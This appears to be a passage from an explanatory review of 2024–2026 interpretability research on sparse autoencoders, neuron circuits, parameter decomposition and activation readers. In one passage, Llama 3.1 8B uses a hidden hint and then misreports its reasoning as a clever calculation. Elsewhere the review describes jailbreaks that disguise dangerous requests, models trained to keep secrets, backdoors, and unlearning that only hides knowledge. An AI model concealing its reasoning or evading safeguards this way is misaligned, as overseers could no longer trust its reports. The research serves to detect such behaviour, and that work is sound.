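The dictionary leaves out part of every activation, and nobody knows what that part contains. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving out up to 35%. When researchers steer a model with an SAE, they can add this remainder back so that the rest of the computation continues normally. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a 2024 demonstration in which the interpretability company Goodfire did this.

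The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary, since one entry in a small dictionary can split into several in a larger one (feature splitting). Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-entry dictionary had three, and a larger one had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits, while the third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected. They saw splitting as a change of resolution, in which a small dictionary summarises a larger one. But entries merge as well as split, so the dictionaries don't form a neat hierarchy, and no size is clearly the right one for counting a model's features.

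Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "city" and "San Francisco" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about San Francisco contains both at strength 1. If a dictionary had one entry for each, the penalty would be 2λ. Training can lower this by pointing the San Francisco entry along the sum of the two directions, which has a length of about 1.41. That entry alone reconstructs the activation perfectly, for a penalty of 1.41λ, and the "city" entry stays at zero. The "city" entry still responds to Chicago and Boston, so its label looks correct, but anyone who uses it to detect cities will miss San Francisco. Smith and colleagues judge that Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption substantially.

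Training data matters as well. Goodfire found that an SAE trained on chat conversations worked better for a chat model than one trained on web text. Goodfire suspected this was because many features that control a chat model's behaviour are active on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web text lacks. Even the same data can produce different dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose on this, "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features".

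These faults matter more because nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check a dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The artificial data may differ from real activations, so the 9% shouldn't be read as an estimate for language models. In another test, the same team restricted training so that the SAEs' directions barely moved from their random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score on those evaluations is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features.

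### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could do a job that matters to people with no interest in interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to be very useful, they should already make something new possible. They chose the job of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data.

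They expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful dictionary entries should be less likely to do so.

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and read its activations at layer 20. The training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to some harmful requests. They turned others into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. This gave 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the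 probes had not been trained on, such as repeating a request in capitals.

The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt.

A probe that used only the best SAE entry could not fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 entries fitted it and also did well on other prompts of the same kind. On the new kinds of prompts, they did distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

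To check whether the SAE was discarding useful information, the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on new kinds of prompts. With an SAE trained further on chat data, the drop on the new kinds was 0.039. The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct evidently contained some of the information that helps a probe generalise.

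The linear probe was almost perfect, so the SAE probes could at best have tied with it. They did worse, which still counts against them, but the reason is unclear. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the dictionary may lack the right entries, or that it may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones. They were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

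The SAEs helped in a way that the scores don't reflect. In an early version of the experiment, one of the entries that best separated the two training datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences before comparing the probes, so the linear probe benefited too. After considering its own results and negative findings from other groups, the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

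### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

At about the same time, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison using 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The study is not fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

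For each dataset, the researchers selected the SAE entries, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a probe on them. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. The researchers then asked whether a practitioner who tries every available method and picks the one that does best on validation data would do better on the test data if SAE probes were among the options.

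With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried harder conditions, in which they thought a dictionary of meaningful concepts should help:

- as few as two training examples;
- unbalanced data, in which as few as 5% of the examples had one of the answers;
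- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples;
- test prompts that differed from the training prompts, for example because they were in another language.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in the first two conditions. In the other two, the researchers could no longer use validation data to choose a probe, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". An entry labeled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99, but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Claude's Golden Gate entry worked across languages, but a label based on English examples does not guarantee that an entry will.

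The researchers also investigated why an earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. That study took each entry's highest value over the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. With the last token alone, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Copying the Anthropic approach raised that share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave the baselines a good way to combine information from the whole prompt. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe this as a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

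Across eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Discovering concepts that nobody named

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept these negative results but argue that they apply only to detecting concepts specified in advance. Someone training a probe for harmful intent, for example, must already have thought of that concept and collected examples of it. An SAE is at a disadvantage on such a task because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. But unlike a probe, a dictionary can produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

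Their main evidence comes from a method they developed for finding hypotheses in text. Given a set of news headlines and the number of readers each attracted, they train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and select the entries that best predict readership. A language model then describes what those entries respond to. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

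Their second example comes from a study in which Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active when the first line ended, so the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second. Researchers could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but they would have needed a reason to look for it.

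Peng and colleagues add that faulty entries do less harm in discovery. An entry that misses some of the headlines that fit its label is a poor detector, but it can still be a useful source of hypotheses. Researchers can label the headlines directly and test whether the concept predicts readership, without using the SAE again.

The sparse-probing study weakens this argument in one respect. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE entry that was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Three language models, by majority vote, judged about 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong. Ordinary logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences, without an SAE. In another dataset, an SAE entry revealed that AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. The researchers showed that they could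 have learned the same thing by running an ordinary probe over other text and looking at what activated it most.

Even so, they acknowledge that an ordinary probe gives a single direction, while an SAE can separate several patterns, and its features may already be labeled. The case for SAEs is therefore strongest when researchers have many possible explanations and can test the promising ones independently. As with attribution graphs, a search that finds nothing dangerous is weak evidence that nothing dangerous is there, because the dictionary may lack the relevant feature.

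### Uses in 2026

Most of the uses Peng and colleagues describe involve this kind of exploration. Researchers compare versions of a model by looking for entries that are more active in the output of one than the other. One comparison found that the larger of two open models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Others look for unexpected preferences in the human ratings that developers use to train chat models. In one dataset, raters tended to favour toxic responses and mark down those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Biologists apply SAEs to protein models, where some entries predict properties such as stability at high temperatures.

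Shi and colleagues' 2026 survey also covers monitoring, steering, removing knowledge from a model and tracing circuits, and concludes that learned features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. SAEs have become less favored for controlling chat models directly. Prompting outperformed them in a large comparison of steering methods, and Goodfire retired its SAE demo and the demo's API in February 2026.

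## Reading neurons and weights directly

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to interpret. During 2026 several groups tested whether that was true. If most neurons are interpretable, researchers can study them directly, without using an SAE, a second network that introduces reconstruction errors. Another group has been splitting up the weights instead, which takes far more computing power.

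### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons of neurons with SAE entries were unfair to neurons. Those comparisons used the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations, and each number in that output is a sum over thousands of neurons.

The team, from the research organisation Transluce, compared the options on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". The output of interest is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". They estimated each neuron's importance to this output as:

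importance = (a on "The parents" − a on "The parent") × (change in the output per unit of a)

They then kept only the most important neurons, set the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

"Nothing" means the model's output when every neuron is set to its average. If the full model's output is 4.0, the "nothing" output is 0 and the circuit's output is 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, disabling the circuit and keeping everything else. The same formula should then give a value near 0; if it doesn't, the circuit is incomplete.

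Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layers' outputs, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The remaining gap came from how importance was estimated. The usual method averages the second factor over several points between the two inputs, which is slow and noisy. A newer method called RelP needs only one calculation because it holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed, much as attribution graphs do. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, and SAE circuits needed about as many entries.

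A neuron circuit has no error nodes because it doesn't approximate any part of the model. But like an attribution graph, it doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. The connections are also much harder to read than the list of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

They also repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic's researchers had studied with a transcoder. Their method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched groups in Anthropic's graph such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The match partly results from this selection, so the steering results are better evidence. Changing the activations of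 five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

### The argument that superposition was a misreading

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks the field misread its founding examples of superposition. The best known is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *Zoom In* treated the two as having nothing visual in common. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest relaying an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now says the neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

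The other example was the car feature spread over several dog neurons. The team assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from these. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. This suggests that the originals were hard to interpret because of a training problem, not a shortage of neurons.

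The most useful part of the experiment was varying the model's size over a 300-fold range, because the two explanations predict different results when a network has few neurons. If superposition is right, a small network should pack unrelated features into the same neuron. Cammarata instead found that neurons in small versions covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger versions it split into neurons for particular kinds.

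Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who published a quick critique of the essay, finds the evidence against superposition less convincing. Many of the essay's experiments shrink a layer drastically, in one case to 10 neurons, and superposition shouldn't be expected there because it only works well in high dimensions. Heimersheim also distinguishes two kinds of superposition. A network can store more features than its list of activations has dimensions, and it can compute more functions than it has neurons. Even if Cammarata is right that neurons are clean, the residual stream could still hold many overlapping features.

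To explain neurons that still look polysemantic, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job during training and then takes on related ones, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its inputs unrelated, although the earlier steps connect them. Heimersheim likes this idea as an explanation of why neurons end up with related concepts, but doesn't accept the broader theory of learning that Cammarata builds on it.

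The essay's most quoted number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

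Some of this difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some from how one defines a neuron's job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its apparent job depends on whether one counts the weak responses. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises readers not to rely too heavily on the 90% figure. The tools could also make a neuron look less specialized than it was. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the software missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

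### Goodfire's measurements on a larger model

A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose neurons are of a type called SwiGLU. Such a neuron has two lists of input weights, a "gate" g and an "up" list u, and multiplies their results:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

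SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, and the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. But if g · x is −4, SiLU gives only −0.07, and the activation is −0.14 when u · x is 2. The gate determines whether the neuron has much effect, and the up list largely determines the sign. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's output weights from the stream instead of adding them, which is why the two poles can have different effects.

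Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is also a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer consists of many smaller "experts", and a router chooses a few of them for each token. To see how many neurons matter at once, Tigges and colleagues ranked the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts by the strength of their activations, kept the top 320, and set the other 92.2% to zero. They did this in every layer for every token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

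To find out what the strong activations do, they next traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output, and called the result a subcircuit. They then grouped a neuron's subcircuits into "modes", each of which covers one kind of computation. One neuron deals mostly with Colorado, for example, but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were truly polysemantic. Grouping subcircuits is a better way to count a neuron's meanings than reading the texts that activate it, because two texts can look unrelated even though the neuron does the same thing in both.

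AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons after running experiments on them, and the researchers scored the descriptions in several ways:

- A language model that had read the description predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that removing the neuron does, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
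- A language model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a description of "Colorado" will beat random text even if the neuron responds only to Denver's sports teams. The simulation test is stricter, since a vague description gives poor predictions of when and how strongly a neuron is active. But the simulation test covers only strong activations, and one of Heimersheim's worries about the essay was that the most strongly activating examples give a plausible but incomplete picture. Goodfire responds with the sparsity test. If weak activations can be removed with little effect, a description that ignores them leaves out little that matters.

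### Looking at what a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a similar view by another route (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Researchers usually describe neurons by what activates them, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John".

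In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, so the researchers usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong. Because the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

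A neuron that promotes "John" helps explain the model's next word, but it would be bad at detecting password cracking. The pair's second post, Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for practical tasks like this. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the texts that activated them most and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE probes also failed to beat classifiers of this kind. Neurons may still be the better choice when there are no examples of the behaviour, because this method needs no labels.

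The neurons worked about as well for steering as trained methods did. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* describes another steering method, which builds on Transluce's circuits and picks out neurons by contrasting cases of a behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with their original versions, neuron by neuron. This helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into the models, such as backdoors, which are responses to a secret trigger. They then applied the comparison to models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

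### How much a readable neuron explains

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

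| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The increases look very different partly because the families span different ranges of size. Factors other than size also matter, since the smallest Granite model in the table needs more neurons than the largest OLMo model.

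This result doesn't conflict with the 200-neuron circuits, which account for one choice between a singular and a plural verb, whereas the 286,000 neurons have to support everything the model predicts. It shows that labelling neurons is a small part of the work, not that single neurons are hard to read. Someone with a perfect label for every neuron would still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one token, and that number grows with the model.

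inneratom-ai raises two further problems with mixture-of-experts models. Goodfire left one "shared" expert, which processes every token, out of its test. If it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. (If all the neurons compete in one ranking, 12% are enough.) The other problem is that a neuron in an expert only ever receives the tokens that the router sends it, and may look selective for that reason alone. In two other models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The study has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. A follow-up study will test the claim about 90% of poles.

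The choice of text also matters. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so a method that works on ordinary text may fail where people need it most. The writer suggests testing methods on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and checking whether the explanation is more informative than just reading the prompt.

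Heimersheim expects neurons to be insufficient for a more basic reason. Language models seem to perform more independent computations, such as looking up facts, than they have neurons. If so, some computations must be spread over several neurons that also take part in other computations, and labeling neurons one at a time would not reveal them. Shone and Dunlap found that facts involve many neurons, which fits this expectation, although they also found the neurons readable.

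Other well-known researchers were even less enthusiastic, at least as MIT Technology Review reported their views. In the account relayed by *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Potts gave feedback on a draft of the Transluce paper, so he is not opposed to work on neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because researchers can know what individual parts of a model respond to without knowing how the whole model works.

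A second digest from the same outlet, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. It also reports that Cammarata, in reply, agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. These concessions cover most of what Heimersheim disputes.

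All three critics responded to the essay before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. The measurements answer the complaint that the case was only a hunch, but not the objection about combinations, because they score descriptions one neuron at a time.

### Splitting up the weights

Neurons exist only in the MLP layers, so even a complete account of them would leave out attention. Parameter decomposition applies to both MLP and attention layers. It splits a model's weights into simple pieces, and the model should need only a few of them for any given input. In 2025 Sharkey hoped it would solve the problems with sparse dictionaries, but nobody had yet made it work on a full language model.

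The first version, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, split the whole network into components that add up to the original weights, and allowed only the few most influential ones to be active on each example. It was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by using smaller pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a small but complete language model with a third version, called VPD. It works roughly as follows:

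1. Write each table of weights W as a sum of pieces called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ:

   W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads one direction v in its input x and writes along one direction u, so its output is u × (v · x). There can be more subcomponents than the table has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Training pushes Δ towards zero. For each token, a second network estimates how important each subcomponent is, as a number g between 0 (not needed) and 1 (indispensable). The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1, so one with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount, even to zero. It runs the model with these altered weights and compares the predictions with the original model's. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the second network so that the predictions stay close, while few subcomponents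 count as important and each is important only rarely.

Step 3 is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to some activation and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly suggest that the model uses neither. Removing just one makes the activation wrong by 2, so the method has to treat both as important. With thousands of subcomponents, there are too many combinations to check them all, so VPD tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage. This search is the main addition to the earlier method.

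The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Of its 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. Many have a clear role, including in attention, where they often span several heads. For example, one pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing the weights by hand.

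The decomposition loses a good deal of the model's ability. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the original model's level after about 12% of its training. With random removals the loss was 2.84, equivalent to 27% of training. The search for damaging combinations is a harder test, and the result depends on how long it runs. After 20 steps of search the altered model still wrote text that made some sense, but after 160 steps its predictions bore no resemblance to the original's. The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable.

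In the small model, a rise in loss of less than 5% (from 2.71 to 2.84) was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training. The 2.9% rise in Goodfire's neuron test is therefore not obviously modest, though the relation may well differ in a model as large as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training. Part of that advantage came from the training goal, since VPD trains on the model's final output and transcoders usually imitate single layers. When all the methods had the same goal, VPD was no longer consistently ahead. But transcoders did worse than VPD when they were tested differently from how they were trained. VPD also showed less feature splitting.

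In their announcement, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in Goodfire's neuron test, is about 500 times larger than the one they decomposed, and decomposing a large model completely would take vast computing power. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, therefore decompose only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs and put everything else into one large remainder. They extracted the parts of a four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages, using about 7% of the computation that fully decomposing the model had taken. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other text. The targeted method gives up on a complete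 account of the model, and it requires someone to know in advance which inputs matter.

Edits like these are a reasonable test of whether the pieces are real. In a hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a researcher fine-tuned the 67-million-parameter model through selected subcomponents and got better results after switching to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Heimersheim asked of an experiment that used subcomponents to suppress German whether an SAE would have done the same. Heimersheim expects VPD to do better, but wants to know by how much before drawing conclusions.

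## Training models to describe activations in words

An activation reader is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. It is usually a copy of the model under study (the target model) with some extra training. Researchers using an activation reader don't have to interpret a set of parts, as they do with circuits, dictionaries, neurons and weight components.

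### From a secret word to an answer

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested their reader on models that keep a secret. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it, even when the user asks. Karvonen and colleagues looked for the word in four steps:

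1. Run the target model on a prompt that asks about the secret. Save the activations from a middle layer at every token.
2. Write a prompt for the reader, which they call an activation oracle. It contains the layer number, one question mark for each saved list of activations, and a question about the secret word.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved list v to the oracle's own activations h at the matching question mark:

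   h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

4. Let the oracle write its answer, and compare the answer with the real word.

The formula gives v the same length as h, keeping its direction, and adds the result to h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), its direction is (0, 1), so the oracle continues with (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9).

The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method with access to the model's internals, which looks at the words a middle layer already makes likely. The oracle also beat such methods on two other secrecy tasks, but in one case by only 59% to 52%. On one of the three tasks, it did worse than a method that needs no access to the internals, such as having the model complete a message that begins "The secret is".

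A score of 21% means that about four in five answers were wrong. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so its wrong answers read much like its right ones.

### Where the training signal comes from

Training a model to describe activations requires examples with known answers, but nobody knows in general what an activation means. Some early methods, such as Patchscopes, skipped training and inserted activations into an unmodified model. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, the model then has to handle a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

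Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, solved this by choosing the answer in advance. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saved its activations during the conversation. A language model then wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as what tone the assistant takes. They trained the reader on 16,732 such examples. In some of them, it received activations from the conversation but not from the instruction, so that it couldn't simply copy the instruction.

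Karvonen and colleagues kept this dataset and added two sources. One was a set of existing yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The other was ordinary text, in which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. This prediction task needs no labels, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. The team used about a million examples in total. Training the oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took 10 GPU-hours.

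Transluce's reader also learns from ordinary text, but it receives much less of each activation. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder that has to predict the text that follows from those concepts alone. The researchers then trained the decoder further on questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as the user's marital status. The encoder never receives the questions, so it can't tailor its list of concepts to a particular answer.

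The researchers tested the decoder on behaviour that Llama 3.1 8B tends not to report. In one test, the model answered questions like "What is the 9,950th prime?" using a "top-secret shortcut" in the prompt that contained the answer. When asked about shortcuts, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder often revealed the hint, though it did best with the concept bottleneck removed, and a LatentQA-style reader came a close second. In another test, jailbreaks disguised requests for dangerous instructions. When the request was framed as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while the LatentQA-style reader and direct questioning of the model each revealed it less than 30% of the time. With a different disguise, the bottleneck removed most of the relevant information.

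### Answers that come from the reader's own guess

A reader is a language model with its own knowledge. If it can infer from the activations that the text mentions Japan, it can answer "yen" to a question about currency without any information about how the target model stores that fact. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the readers' success such guesses explain.

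Li and colleagues began with a text-only control, which gave a language model the original text and the question but no activations. On six kinds of factual question from earlier tests, the control got 64% right with Llama, the same as the LatentQA-trained reader. With Ministral, a model of similar size, the control got 68% and the reader 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had a language model answer from the reconstruction. This matched the reader on most of the questions. The factual test therefore can't distinguish a reader that understands activations from one that recovers the text and then answers from memory.

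A better test uses facts that only the target model was trained on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, then gave the reader their activations on prompts that didn't state the facts. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama, averaged over six attributes such as favourite food.

| Facts the target model had learned | LatentQA-trained reader | Text-only control |
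|---|---|---|
| Typical of people with that name | 33% | 15% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | 3–4% | 1% |
| Invented names with invented answers | 0% | 0% |

Most of the reader's success disappeared once a name no longer gave away the answer. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, pairing a reader trained on the invented facts with a target model that had not been trained on them. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but this one gave the invented answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but even a lucky guess meant that the reader was reporting information that the target model didn't contain.

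Activation oracles do better on this test. Karvonen and colleagues repeated it with shuffled facts, and their oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%. None of these oracles was trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Together with the results on secret words, which also don't appear in the prompt, this is good evidence that some of what oracles report comes from the activations, though much of it clearly doesn't.

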